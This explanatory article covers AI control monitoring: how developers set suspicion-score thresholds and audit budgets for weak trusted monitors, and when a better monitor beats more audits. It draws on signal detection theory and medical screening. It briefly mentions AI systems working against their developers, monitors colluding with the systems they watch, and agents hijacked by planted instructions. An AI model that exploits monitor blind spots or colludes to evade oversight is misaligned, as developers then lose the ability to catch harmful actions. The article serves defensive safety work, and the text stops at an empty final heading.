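# Improving weak AI monitors or improving their thresholds and audit budgets

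## Monitors, thresholds and audits when attacks are rare

In AI safety, a monitor is a model or program that reads an AI system's actions and gives each one a suspicion score. The system might be an agent that edits code, sends email or moves money. It may take far more actions than people can read, so people read only those with the highest scores. This closer check is called an audit, and it takes much more effort than scoring. The purpose of an audit is to find attacks, which are harmful actions of the kind the monitor is meant to catch, whatever their cause. Every other action counts as benign.

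A developer with a weak monitor could spend money on a better one, whose scores separate attacks from ordinary work more cleanly. The developer could also make better use of the existing scores, by working out which score should trigger an audit or by paying for more audits. Doctors and aircraft inspectors face much the same choice. In *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) treated medical diagnosis and aircraft inspection as the same kind of problem and described two ways to do better, which are to make the evidence more accurate and to place the decision threshold well. The second is less obvious, and they found that few people had tried to evaluate methods for doing it.

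Two further ideas come from research on AI control, which studies safeguards that should hold even if an AI system is working against its developers. A trusted monitor is one that developers are confident is not working against them, and an audit budget is the share of all actions they have the resources to audit. Trusted monitors tend to be weaker models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that the simplest protection against a monitor colluding with the system it watches is to use a monitor incapable of colluding. A model too limited to collude will often be too limited to recognise a subtle attack, so developers have reason to plan for a weak monitor. *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a statement of research priorities in AI safety, includes having people, together with "relatively trusted weaker systems", monitor smarter,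 untrusted systems.

### Four outcomes and a threshold

The threshold is the score at or above which the monitor flags an action. Medical testing calls it a cut-off. Once the developer has fixed it, every action ends in one of four ways. The monitor flags an attack (a true positive) or misses it (a false negative), and it flags a benign action (a false positive) or lets it pass (a true negative). Three ratios summarise the counts:

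- **Recall** is the share of attacks that the monitor flags. Medicine calls it sensitivity. The miss rate is one minus recall.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of benign actions that the monitor flags, or one minus what medicine calls specificity.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged actions that are attacks, which medicine calls positive predictive value.

Recall is calculated only from attacks and the false positive rate only from benign actions, so neither changes merely because attacks become rarer. Precision is calculated from both, so it does change.

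Monitors make errors because the scores of benign actions and attacks overlap. Swets and colleagues illustrate this kind of overlap with eye pressure. In their drawing, healthy eyes range from 0 to 40 units and eyes with glaucoma from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A monitor's scores can be drawn the same way, as two bell curves with benign actions on the left, attacks on the right, and the threshold as a vertical line through both. Recall is the share of the attack curve to the right of the line, and the false positive rate is the share of the benign curve to the right of it. Both rise as the line moves left and fall as it moves right.

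Each threshold gives an operating point, a pair of recall and false positive rate. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots all the operating points one monitor can reach, with recall on the vertical axis and the false positive rate on the horizontal. Changing the threshold moves the developer along the curve, while a better monitor has a higher curve. The slope at any point is the likelihood ratio at that threshold, which is how many times more likely an attack is to get that score than a benign action is. The rule for choosing the best threshold uses this ratio.

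A monitor's discrimination is how well its scores separate attacks from benign actions, whatever the threshold. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign action. The AUC is 0.5 for a monitor that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. A monitor with an AUC of 0.75 gives the attack the higher score in three out of four such pairs, on average.

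### The normal model

A second measure, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average attack score and the average benign score, in standard deviations. It is especially useful if we assume that both groups of scores follow normal distributions with the same spread. We can then rescale the scores so that the benign average is 0, the attack average is d′ and both standard deviations are 1. Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

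The AUC follows from the random pair. The difference between an attack score and a benign score is itself normal, with mean d′ and standard deviation √2, and the chance that it is positive is

AUC = Φ(d′/√2).

Recall takes one more step. To hold the false positive rate at α, the threshold must sit at z = Φ⁻¹(1 − α), the point that a share α of benign scores exceeds. The share of attack scores above that point is

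recall = Φ(d′ − z).

The second formula can also be solved for d′, so one operating point is enough to estimate it and to distinguish a better monitor from a moved threshold. Swets and colleagues give an example from mammography in which a strict threshold yields a recall of 80% with a false positive rate of 20%, and a lenient one yields 95% with 50%. Under the normal model, d′ is 1.68 for the first pair and 1.64 for the second, so they lie on almost the same curve. The lenient threshold finds 15 more of every 100 cancers and raises 30 more false alarms per 100 healthy women, although the X-rays are no more informative.

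Real scores are only roughly normal. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested detectors that read the logs of AI agents for signs that someone's planted instructions had taken the agent over. One detector had an AUC of 0.879 and a false positive rate of 19.2%. The normal model predicts a recall of 78% at that rate, and the measured recall was 77%. For another detector, with an AUC of 0.936 and a false positive rate of 4.5%, predicted and measured recall are both 68%. For a monitor made from a prompted language model, the normal model predicts 71%, but the measured recall was 77%. These predictions are fairly close, but none is for a false positive rate as low as 1%. At that rate, recall depends on the thin upper tails of both curves, and a small departure from the normal shape can change it a lot.

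Coarse scores cause a different problem. Many monitors score on a short scale, such as 1 to 10. If 3% of benign actions receive the top score, the developer can flag either at least 3% of them or none, so no threshold fits a 1% budget. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) calls this a saturation floor.

The AUC averages over every threshold, but a developer who can audit 1% of actions will only use the far left edge of the curve. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) makes this objection and defines the task as finding the threshold with the highest recall among those that keep false alarms within the budget. Two monitors with the same AUC can differ widely in recall at that threshold. The equal-variance normal model rules out such differences because d′ fixes the whole curve, which makes the model convenient but is also the main reason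 not to rely on it too heavily.

### What rarity does to an alarm

The base rate is the share of all actions that are attacks (prevalence, in medicine). Bayes' rule gives precision from the base rate π, recall R and the false positive rate F:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

The rule is simpler in terms of odds, where a flag multiplies the odds that an action is an attack by R/F. If the odds start very low, even a large multiplier can leave them low. For example, suppose a disease affects one person in 10,000, and a test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. A positive result multiplies the odds of illness by 99, but the patient's chance of being ill is still only about 1%.

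That example comes from Axelsson (2000), *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the classic statement of the problem for computer security. Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each touching ten records, give a base rate of 2 in 100,000. With perfect recall and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, precision is 66%. If recall drops to 70%, precision drops only to 58%. But if the false positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, precision falls to about 2%, even with perfect recall. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions. Several systems with published results at the time had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high.

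The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but the standard Axelsson applied to it is less certain. Axelsson assumed that security staff stop believing a device once about half its alarms are false. He based this on studies of power stations and other industrial plants, because nobody had run the experiment in computer security. Whether a precision of 2% is too low to be useful depends on what a check costs and what a caught intrusion is worth.

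The base rate also affects how many false alarms come with extra recall. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes* (Bentley, Catanzaro and Ganiats, 2012) compares two blood tests for latent tuberculosis. Switching from one to the other raises recall from 81% to 88% and the false positive rate from 1% to 14%. In the United States, where about 5% of people carry the infection, the switch adds 37.7 false alarms for each additional case found. In Ivory Coast, where about 55% do, it adds 1.5. The whole difference comes from the base rate because Bentley and colleagues held the accuracy of both tests constant across countries, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

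Present-day monitors for AI agents show the same pattern. When Abbasi and colleagues set the share of attacked sessions to 2%, the detector with an AUC of 0.879 has a precision of only 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for each true one. At a 0.1% share, they calculate a precision of 0.4%. Precision also depends on the kind of benign work. At the 2% rate, it is 11.7% if all the benign sessions are ordinary and 3.9% if all of them are hard cases chosen to be difficult to tell from attacks. These effects are rarely visible in published tests. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples.

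### A running example

The following figures will serve to compare the investments. They are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in a real deployment.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Actions per day | 1,000,000 |
| Attacks per day | 10 |
| AUC of the monitor | 0.75 (d′ about 0.95) |
| Audit budget | 1% of actions, or 10,000 a day |
| Cost of an audit | $20 |
| Saving per attack caught | $1 million |

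The example assumes that auditors recognise every attack they review and clear every benign action, but real auditors make mistakes. The base rate, 1 in 100,000, is half of Axelsson's. The 1% audit budget has precedents. According to Pramod and colleagues, Greenblatt and co-authors allowed audits of 2% in their work on AI control, and *Back to Basics* (2026) describes a monitor that is told auditors will see only the top 1% of scores.

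When attacks are this rare, the audit budget, as a share of all actions, nearly equals the false positive rate. The budget covers every action the monitor flags, but at most ten of the day's 10,000 flagged actions can be attacks. So α is 0.01, z is 2.33, and recall is Φ(0.95 − 2.33), or about 8.5%.

The monitor therefore catches 0.85 attacks a day, or about six a week, and misses the other nine or so each day. Catching one attack takes about 12,000 audits and costs about $235,000. The monitor performs badly by Axelsson's standard of one true alarm in two, but the audits are profitable because each catch saves $1 million. Auditing 10,000 actions a day at random would lose money, since it would catch one attack every ten days at $2 million each. Even this weak monitor makes each audit 8.5 times as productive as a random one.

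A conventional test could easily overstate the share of flags that are attacks. On a test set that is half attacks, the same monitor at the same threshold has a precision of 89%, compared with 0.0085% in the example. Pramod and colleagues note more generally that a benchmark's designers choose its share of attacks, which is far higher than any real one, so precision measured on a benchmark is a poor guide to precision in deployment. Recall at a fixed false positive rate does not depend on that share.

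With the false positive rate held at 1%, precision also rises almost in proportion to recall. A monitor that catches twice as many attacks with the same number of audits halves the audits per catch. The developer can instead keep the monitor and change the false positive rate. Auditors check every flagged action here, so the threshold determines the number of audits. To audit 2% of actions instead of 1%, the developer lowers the threshold from 2.33 to 2.05 standard deviations above the average benign score.

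## Choosing the threshold and the audit budget

Auditing 2% of actions instead of 1% raises the expected number of attacks caught per day from 0.85 to 1.36. Catching the extra half an attack saves about $500,000 and the extra 10,000 audits cost $200,000, so the increase is worthwhile. The next 10,000 audits may be worthwhile too, but each further batch covers less suspicious actions, and eventually a batch costs more than it saves. The best threshold is just before that point, and the developer can calculate it.

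### The likelihood-ratio rule

Suppose the developer is deciding whether to audit the actions in one narrow band of scores. Let f₁ be the share of attacks that score in the band and f₀ the share of benign actions that do. With N actions a day and a base rate of π, the band contains Nπf₁ attacks and N(1 − π)f₀ benign actions. If each catch brings a net gain of G and each false alarm costs C, auditing the band brings in Nπf₁G and costs N(1 − π)f₀C. It is worth doing when

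f₁/f₀ ≥ ((1 − π)/π) × (C/G).

The left side is the likelihood ratio for that band. The right side is the odds against an attack, multiplied by the loss from a false alarm and divided by the net gain from a catch. If the likelihood ratio rises steadily with the score, as it does in the normal model, the bands that pass this test are exactly those above a certain score, so a single threshold is enough.

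Swets and colleagues credit the formula to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954 for detecting electronic signals. In its general form, C is the difference in value between passing a benign action and flagging it, and G is the difference in value between catching an attack and missing it. People who cannot estimate either value can estimate just their ratio. When Swets and colleagues wrote in 2000, weather forecasters serving businesses had used the formula for 25 years, but people in most other fields had ignored it.

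In the running example, the odds against an attack are 99,999 to 1. A false alarm costs $20, and a catch brings in $1 million less the $20 audit. The right side of the formula comes to 2.0, so the monitor should flag any score that is at least twice as likely to come from an attack as from a benign action. In the normal model, the score at which the likelihood ratio equals L is

z = (ln L)/d′ + d′/2.

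For L = 2 and d′ = 0.95, the threshold z is 1.20. About 11.4% of benign actions and 40% of attacks score above it. Auditors would check about 114,000 actions a day and catch four of the ten attacks. That saves $4.01 million and costs $2.29 million, for a daily net value of $1.73 million, compared with $0.65 million under the 1% budget.

An audit breaks even at a likelihood ratio of 2. An action with that score has only a 1 in 50,000 chance of being an attack, but catching an attack saves $1 million, so the expected saving is $20, which is the price of the audit.

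Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) express the same rule as a probability in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*. They recommend intervening when the probability of disease is at least C/(C + G). For a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, they score each outcome by the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe harm: 5 for a false alarm, 95 for a missed cancer and 15 for a cancer that doctors find and treat. C is therefore 5, G is 95 − 15 = 80, and the threshold is 5/85, or about 6%. This version works only if the model's probabilities are accurate. A monitor's suspicion score of 7 out of 10 does not mean a 70% chance of an attack, so a developer would first have to work out how often actions with that score are attacks.

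Software often picks the threshold that minimises the total number of errors, which treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. For the tumour model, that threshold is 31%. The false positive rate falls from 39% to 15%, but recall also falls from 98% to 88%, so doctors miss 12 cancers in 100 instead of 2. In the running example, where attacks are rare, flagging nothing produces the fewest errors. It is correct for 99.999% of actions but misses every attack.

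The rule is hard to use because, as Wynants and colleagues acknowledge, reliable data on costs are rarely available. They suggest asking how many false alarms people would accept to find one true case, and testing the model over a range of plausible answers. For a monitor, the question would be how many benign actions the developer is willing to audit to catch one attack. The figures in the running example imply an answer of about 50,000.

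### Working with a fixed budget

If a developer can't change the number of auditors, the best policy is to rank actions by score and audit from the top until the budget runs out. As long as the likelihood ratio rises with the score, no other selection of the same size catches more attacks on average, because swapping an audited action for a lower-scoring one means auditing an action that is less likely to be an attack. This policy requires no estimate of the base rate or the value of catching an attack, so following it doesn't show the developer whether the budget is the right size.

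The likelihood ratio at the threshold shows whether the audit budget is large enough. With a 1% budget it is 5.8, well above the minimum of 2 set by the likelihood-ratio rule. The next action on the list has a 5.8 in 100,000 chance of being an attack, so auditing it is worth about $58 and costs $20. The developer should keep adding audits until the ratio falls to 2, where the next audit is worth exactly $20. At that point the budget policy and the likelihood-ratio rule give the same threshold. If recruiting and training more auditors would push the price of an extra audit above $58, the 1% budget is already large enough.

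The table shows the running example at a range of budgets. The last column is the cost of catching one more attack by auditing slightly further down the list.

| Share of actions audited | Attacks caught per day | Audit cost per day | Net value per day | Cost of one more catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.85 | $0.20 million | $0.65 million | $0.34 million |
| 2% | 1.36 | $0.40 million | $0.96 million | $0.44 million |
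| 5% | 2.45 | $1.00 million | $1.45 million | $0.66 million |
| 11.4% | 4.01 | $2.29 million | $1.73 million | $1.00 million |
| 20% | 5.45 | $4.00 million | $1.45 million | $1.41 million |
| 30% | 6.66 | $6.00 million | $0.66 million | $1.91 million |
| 50% | 8.30 | $10.00 million | −$1.70 million | $3.15 million |

Net value is 2.7 times higher in the best row than in the first, with no change to the monitor, but achieving it takes more than eleven times as many audits. Tuning the threshold can improve results without adding auditors if a developer has spare auditors or has set the threshold carelessly. When auditors already check as many actions as they can, lowering the threshold only lengthens the queue of actions waiting for an audit.

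The best budget also depends heavily on the stakes. Suppose a catch saves $100,000 instead of $1 million. The rule then requires a likelihood ratio of 20, so the monitor should flag only about 0.015% of actions, or 150 a day. It would catch one attack every 26 days and earn about $900 a day after costs, though this figure is rough because the normal model is least reliable this far into the tail. A developer who kept the 1% budget would lose about $115,000 a day. The threshold, number of audits and daily profit or loss would be the same if a catch still saved $1 million but there were only one attack a day, because the rule depends on the base rate multiplied by the gain. Catches would be ten times rarer but worth ten times as much each. In either case, no threshold would make the monitor worth much without better discrimination.

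### Average and marginal costs

The last column of the table matters more than the average cost of a catch. At a 20% budget, the average catch costs about $734,000, but the last few cost $1.41 million each, which is more than the $1 million a catch is worth. A developer who looked only at the average would keep adding audits until they covered about 36% of actions, at which point the whole programme would have no net benefit.

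The classic warning about this error comes from medicine. A stool guaiac is a cheap chemical test for traces of blood in the stool, which can be a sign of bowel cancer. In 1975, when the American Cancer Society recommended six of these tests, Neuhauser and Lewicki asked what the sixth one added. *Cost-effectiveness analysis* (Baker, 1999) sets out their calculation for 10,000 people, of whom 72 have cancer. Each test finds 11 of every 12 remaining cancers and raises a false alarm for 3% of healthy people. Anyone who tests positive gets a bowel X-ray and no more guaiac tests.

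| Test | Extra cancers found | Cost of the test (rounded) | Cost per extra cancer (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 66 | $77,500 | $1,200 |
| Second | 5.5 | $30,000 | $5,500 |
| Third | 0.46 | $22,500 | $49,000 |
| Fourth | 0.04 | $18,000 | $470,000 |
| Fifth | 0.003 | $15,000 | $4.7 million |
| Sixth | 0.0003 | $12,500 | $47 million |

The six tests together cost an average of $2,441 per cancer found. The sixth test alone costs $47 million per additional cancer found, because the first five find almost all of them. According to Baker, the American Cancer Society recommended fewer tests after the article appeared.

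The $47 million figure became famous, but the economists Brown and Burrows (1990) later rejected it outright in *The sixth stool guaiac test: $47 Million that never was*.

One reason for caution is that the calculation assumes the tests are independent, so a cancer missed five times still has an 11 in 12 chance of showing up on the sixth test. Real misses may have a common cause, such as a tumour that seldom bleeds. Suppose that 60 of the 72 cancers always give a positive result and the other 12 do so half the time. The first test still finds 66 cancers, but the sixth now finds 0.19 of a cancer, at about $67,000 per cancer, roughly 1/700 of the famous figure. Because the first test finds the same number under both assumptions, its results alone cannot show which is right. Returns fall in both cases, but how fast they fall depends on what the earlier checks missed, which somebody has to measure.

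Returns to auditing fall much more slowly in the running example. The cost of one more catch rises only about fourfold between a 1% budget and a 20% budget, whereas the cost per extra cancer in Neuhauser and Lewicki's figures rises about tenfold with each test after the second. A weak monitor ranks many attacks low, so auditors keep finding some as they work down the ranking. This is why the best budget for this monitor is as large as 11%.

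### How much precision the threshold needs

Audit budgets of 5% and 20% each lose about 16% of the best net value, while budgets between 8% and 15% lose at most about 4%. Near the best threshold, an additional audit is worth almost exactly what it costs, so doing somewhat too many or too few makes little difference. Further away, the gap between an audit's value and its cost widens, and the developer wrongly audits or skips more actions, so the loss grows roughly with the square of the error. A threshold that is off by 0.1 standard deviations loses about 1% of the net value. The 5% budget sets the threshold 0.44 standard deviations too high, and the 1% budget sets it 1.12 too high and loses 62%.

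Decision theorists call this a flat maximum. In *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973) remarked that people had rediscovered it "with dismay, perhaps a dozen times". In one of their examples, a listener must say whether a faint tone is present in noise and earns a cent for each right answer. If the listener's cut-off is one standard deviation away from the best one, earnings fall by about 10% or less, however easy or hard the tone is to hear.

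A developer facing rare attacks can lose far more than that 10% from a badly set threshold. A listener who ignores the sound and tosses a coin is still right half the time, so much of the listener's earnings don't depend on listening. With a d′ of 0.95, the same as the monitor's, the listener is right 68% of the time with the best cut-off and 62% of the time with one that is a standard deviation off. Total earnings fall by 10%, but the earnings added by listening fall by more than a third. A developer has no such baseline, because auditing nothing earns nothing from the monitor. In the running example, a threshold one standard deviation too high loses 55% of the net value, and one a standard deviation too low turns a gain of $1.73 million a day into a loss of $0.65 million.

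A weak monitor also makes the threshold sensitive to mistakes in the inputs. The formula for z divides the logarithm of the required likelihood ratio by d′, so a small d′ magnifies any error. Suppose the developer thinks there are five attacks a day when there are really ten. The rule then gives an audit budget of 2.7%, and the net value is $1.11 million, 36% below the best. If the developer instead thinks there are 20, the budget is 32% and the net value is only $0.50 million. To keep the loss under about 16%, the estimate has to be within a factor of about 1.4 of the truth, and few developers are likely to know the rate of attacks that well.

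Tuning the threshold helps a developer a lot if the current threshold is far from the best one, but very little if it is already close. Running too few audits is also a safer error here than running too many, because the loss from overestimating the attack rate by a factor of two is about twice the loss from underestimating it by the same factor.

### Thresholds in HIV testing and aircraft inspection

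Swets and colleagues looked at two fields and found thresholds far from the best setting in both. One was HIV screening, where a blood test measures a continuous quantity and the manufacturer decides how much of it counts as positive. Two widely used tests were equally accurate, each with an AUC of 0.97, but their manufacturers had chosen different thresholds. One test had a recall of 92% and a false positive rate of 5%, while the other had a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 17%. Swets and colleagues could find no published reason for either choice. They also report that a drug company turned down an offer of software that would have let doctors set the threshold for their own patients.

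Clinics used the same thresholds for very different groups. Estimated infections per 100,000 people ranged from 30 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If the harms and benefits are the same for everyone, the best likelihood ratio is about 3,000 for the donors and close to 1 for the clinic visitors. The more lenient of the two tests produces about 13,000 extra false alarms for each extra infection it finds among low-risk donors, compared with about five among methadone clinic visitors.

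The consequences of a false alarm had changed as well. In *Better Decisions through Science* (2000), Swets, Dawes and Monahan explain that manufacturers originally chose the thresholds for screening donated blood, where a false alarm wastes one pint. The thresholds stayed the same when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people, for whom a false alarm means fear and further testing. But by 2000, more accurate follow-up tests had made false diagnoses rare, and Swets and his colleagues concluded that the main question had become whom to test rather than which results to call positive. In this case, better discrimination made the threshold problem much less serious before anyone had solved it.

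The other field was aircraft inspection. In the 1970s, the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and asked technicians to say which were cracked. Ultrasound was used by 121 technicians, and eddy currents, which are electric currents in the metal that a crack disturbs, by 133. Inspecting the same specimens, some technicians called almost nothing cracked and others almost everything, and their false positive rates ran from zero to almost 100%. A missed crack can kill a planeload of passengers, which is a reason to set a lenient threshold, but cracks are so rare that a lenient threshold grounds an unworkable number of sound aircraft. Swets and colleagues found no sign that anyone had worked out the right balance.

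The bases also differed in discrimination, with average AUC ranging from about 0.95 at the best base to 0.55 at the worst, which is barely better than guessing. Agreeing on a sensible threshold could have helped a great deal at the best base. No threshold would have made the inspections much use at the worst, where the technicians needed better training or equipment. Each technician gave only yes-or-no answers, so separating skill from threshold for any one person requires an assumption about the shape of the ROC curve.

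In both cases, thresholds were inconsistent and better ones could have produced a large gain. But Swets and colleagues only calculated that gain and did not test better thresholds in use.

### What people do when they set a threshold themselves

Flat maxima make it difficult for a developer to find a good threshold by trial and error, because a moderately wrong setting worsens results too little for anyone to notice. As von Winterfeldt and Edwards say of costs and payoffs, "they don't punish him much" for failing to choose the best response.

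In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues tested how well people choose an alarm's threshold. In their experiment, 72 engineering students ran a simulated factory in which an alarm showed red for a suspected faulty product and green otherwise. The students set the threshold and could change it after every ten products. In some batches 15% of products were faulty, and in others 85%. The penalty was either 120 points for a miss and 50 for a false alarm, or the reverse. One group of students saw only these figures. Another also saw the recall and false positive rate for each threshold they considered. A third saw what a red or green signal would indicate about a product, including the alarm's precision.

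The students moved their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough, and they responded least to the payoffs. When the payoffs made false alarms the worse error, the best likelihood ratio rose by a factor of almost six, but the students' average setting rose by a factor of only about 1.6. Information about precision helped students adjust to the share of faulty products, bringing them close to the best settings in that respect, but it did not help them adjust to the payoffs. Students who saw precision lost 8.7 points per product on average, compared with 9.9 for those who saw recall and 11.8 for those who saw neither. Only the difference between 8.7 and 11.8 was statistically clear. A second experiment with 57 students gave a similar pattern.

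The students' explanations suggest why. Many said they looked for a threshold that made them about 95% sure of one kind of answer and about 85% sure of the other. Botzer and colleagues found that the average settings matched this description quite well. This approach is reasonable when faults are common, as they were in every batch.

It would work very badly when attacks are rare. At the best threshold in the running example, about one flag in 28,500 is an attack. For even half of the flags to be attacks, the developer would have to set the threshold more than 12 standard deviations above the average benign score, and the monitor would then never flag anything. The students were playing for a few dollars, and professionals with more at stake might do better. Even so, a developer choosing a threshold by eye should consider the cost of catching one more attack as well as precision.

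## How much auditing a better monitor replaces

Even at the best threshold, the monitor in the running example misses six of the day's ten attacks because their scores are too close to those of ordinary work. A monitor that discriminates better would score some of them higher. In the normal model, the formula for recall gives the number of audits this would save.

### The exchange rate

Recall is Φ(d′ − z), so it depends only on the gap between d′ and the threshold z. If a better monitor raises d′ by Δ, the developer can raise z by Δ as well and catch exactly as many attacks as before. The starting value of d′ makes no difference. Fewer benign actions score above the new threshold, and the audits needed fall by a factor of

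α / (1 − Φ(z + Δ)),

where α is the old audit budget and z the old threshold. One full unit of d′ has these effects:

| Old audit budget | New budget, same recall | Reduction in audits |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | 9-fold |
| 1% | 0.044% | 23-fold |
| 0.1% | 0.0022% | 46-fold |

The saving is larger for small budgets because the tail of a normal curve thins out faster the further it is from the average. A full unit is a big improvement, though, and would take the monitor in the running example from an AUC of 0.75 to 0.92.

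A small gain Δ in d′ saves a share of audits roughly equal to Δ × φ(z)/α, where α is the audit budget and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at the threshold. The ratio φ(z)/α is about 1.8 at a 10% budget, 2.7 at 1% and 3.4 at 0.1%. At a 1% budget, the formula gives a saving of about 27% for a gain of 0.1 in d′. The exact saving is 24%, and the approximation gets worse as Δ grows.

Suppose the developer in the running example raises the monitor's AUC from 0.75 to 0.85, which takes d′ from 0.95 to 1.47. With the budget still at 1%, recall rises from 8.5% to 19.5%, so auditors catch 1.95 attacks a day instead of 0.85. To catch that many with the old monitor, they would have to check 3.5% of actions. The better monitor therefore replaces about 25,000 audits a day, which would have cost $500,000. If the developer is content with 0.85 catches a day, the better monitor needs only 2,300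 audits instead of 10,000, which saves about $155,000. The improvement is worth more when used to catch more attacks than when used to cut audits.

The same gain in AUC raises d′ more, and so cuts audits by a larger factor, when the monitor is already good. Going from 0.55 to 0.65 adds 0.37 to d′, going from 0.75 to 0.85 adds 0.51, and going from 0.85 to 0.95 adds 0.86. With a 1% budget and recall held fixed, those three steps cut audits by factors of about 2.8, 4.4 and 14.

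### Improving the monitor, the threshold or both

The table shows the daily net value of the running example with each investment, before subtracting the cost of the better monitor.

| | 1% budget | Best threshold (11.4% budget) |
|---|---|---|
| **AUC 0.75** | $0.65 million | $1.73 million |
| **AUC 0.85** | $1.75 million | $3.75 million |

Improving the monitor or moving the threshold alone adds about $1.1 million a day, but only moving the threshold requires more audits, at 104,000 a day. A developer who cannot find enough auditors for that can choose only from the left-hand column.

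Making both investments adds $3.1 million, about $0.9 million more than the sum of their separate gains. Raising d′ catches attacks that used to score just below the threshold. At a 1% budget, the threshold is 1.37 standard deviations above the old monitor's average attack score. The best threshold is only 0.25 standard deviations above that average, and about 2.5 times as many attacks score near it, so a small improvement in the monitor catches about 2.5 times as many extra attacks there as at a 1% budget.

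This holds only while recall is below 50%. Above 50%, the threshold is below the average attack score, and lowering it further leaves fewer missed attacks for a better monitor to catch, until the developer is auditing everything and doesn't need a monitor.

In this example, switching to a better monitor hardly changes the best audit budget, because it also makes each audit more productive. The best threshold barely changes either, from 1.20 standard deviations above the benign average with the old monitor to 1.21 with the new one.

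The near tie between the two investments is an accident of the $20 audit. Other prices give a clear winner:

| Cost of an audit | Neither change | Threshold only | Monitor only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0.80 million | $5.86 million | $1.90 million | $6.87 million |
| $20 | $0.65 million | $1.73 million | $1.75 million | $3.75 million |
| $100 | −$0.15 million | $0.07 million | $0.95 million | $0.95 million |

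When audits cost $5, the old monitor's best budget is 60% of all actions, so the developer gains most by auditing far more. When audits cost $100, the old monitor is barely worth using at any threshold. With the better monitor, the existing 1% budget is almost exactly right, and adjusting the threshold afterwards adds only about $1,000 a day. Reducing the amount a catch saves has the same effect on the best threshold as raising the price of an audit, because the threshold depends on the ratio between them. If a catch saved $200,000 and audits still cost $20, the ranking would match the bottom row, with every figure divided by five.

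Public agencies face the same choice when they predict who most needs help and then screen the people with the worst predicted outcomes. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) study this choice in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*. They define a prediction-access ratio, which is the extra recall from a small increase in screening divided by the extra recall from a small improvement in prediction. An agency should expand screening if this ratio exceeds the cost of the extra screening divided by the cost of the better prediction. In a model with normally distributed data, and in records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers, expanding screening usually helped more than improving prediction, except when the predictor explained almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes.

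That finding does not carry over to rare attacks. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove their guarantee for cases where the agency screens no more people than are in need, or where at least 15% of the population is in need. An earlier related paper, *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023), recommends expanding access until it roughly matches the share of people in need, then improving prediction. In the running example, access reaches that point at ten audits a day, and the 1% budget is already a thousand times larger.

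At a 1% audit budget, raising the monitor's d′ by 0.1 catches as many extra attacks as 3,000 more audits a day, which would cost $60,000. Improving the monitor is therefore cheaper if it costs less than $60,000 a day. At an 11.4% budget, the same gain is worth 20,500 audits a day, or $410,000, though that is a smaller proportion of the audits done at that budget.

### When the scores are not normal

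The calculations so far assume that attack scores and benign scores have the same spread. Real attacks may well vary more, if some are blatant and others look almost ordinary. Let m be the average attack score and s the spread of attack scores, both measured in standard deviations of the benign scores. Then

recall = Φ((m − z)/s) and AUC = Φ(m/√(1 + s²)).

The exchange rate survives this change. If m rises by Δ, z can still rise by Δ with no loss of recall, whatever s is. But the AUC no longer determines recall at a given budget, as four imaginary monitors show:

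| AUC | Spread of attack scores (s) | Recall at 1% budget | Recall at 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 | 8.5% | 37% |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 23% | 48% |
| 0.85 | 1 | 19.5% | 57% |
| 0.85 | 0.75 | 8.5% | 51% |

If a developer replaces the first monitor with the last, AUC rises by ten points, but the developer catches no more attacks at a 1% audit budget. The new monitor is better at separating attacks from non-attacks in the middle of the score range, which helps at a 10% budget but not at 1%, where the developer audits only the highest scores.

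The ROC curves of the second and third monitors cross, so which one is better depends on the audit budget the developer chooses. The second catches more attacks at any budget below about 2.5%, even though its AUC is ten points lower, and the third catches more above that.

Tests of real monitors show similar mismatches. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* reports results for monitors that read a language model's internal activity. One that detects high-stakes requests has an AUC of 0.957, and one that predicts refusals has an AUC of 0.935. With thresholds set to allow 5% false alarms, the first has a recall of 64% and the second 72%. The normal model predicts the opposite order, 78% and 69%. The two monitors do different tasks, and the thresholds were deliberately cautious, so some of the first monitor's shortfall may not come from the shape of its scores.

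A third monitor in the same paper predicts whether an AI agent will follow instructions that someone has planted in a tool's output. Its AUC is 0.922, for which the normal model predicts a recall of about 64% at a 5% false positive rate. A developer who had seen only the AUC would have expected the monitor to catch about 24 of 38 cases, but at the threshold meant for that rate it caught none. The AUC and this result are not directly comparable, because the AUC compares single attempts while the false alarm limit applies to groups of ten. In addition, 38 cases are too few for a firm result, according to the paper.

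### AUC, partial AUC and recall at a budget

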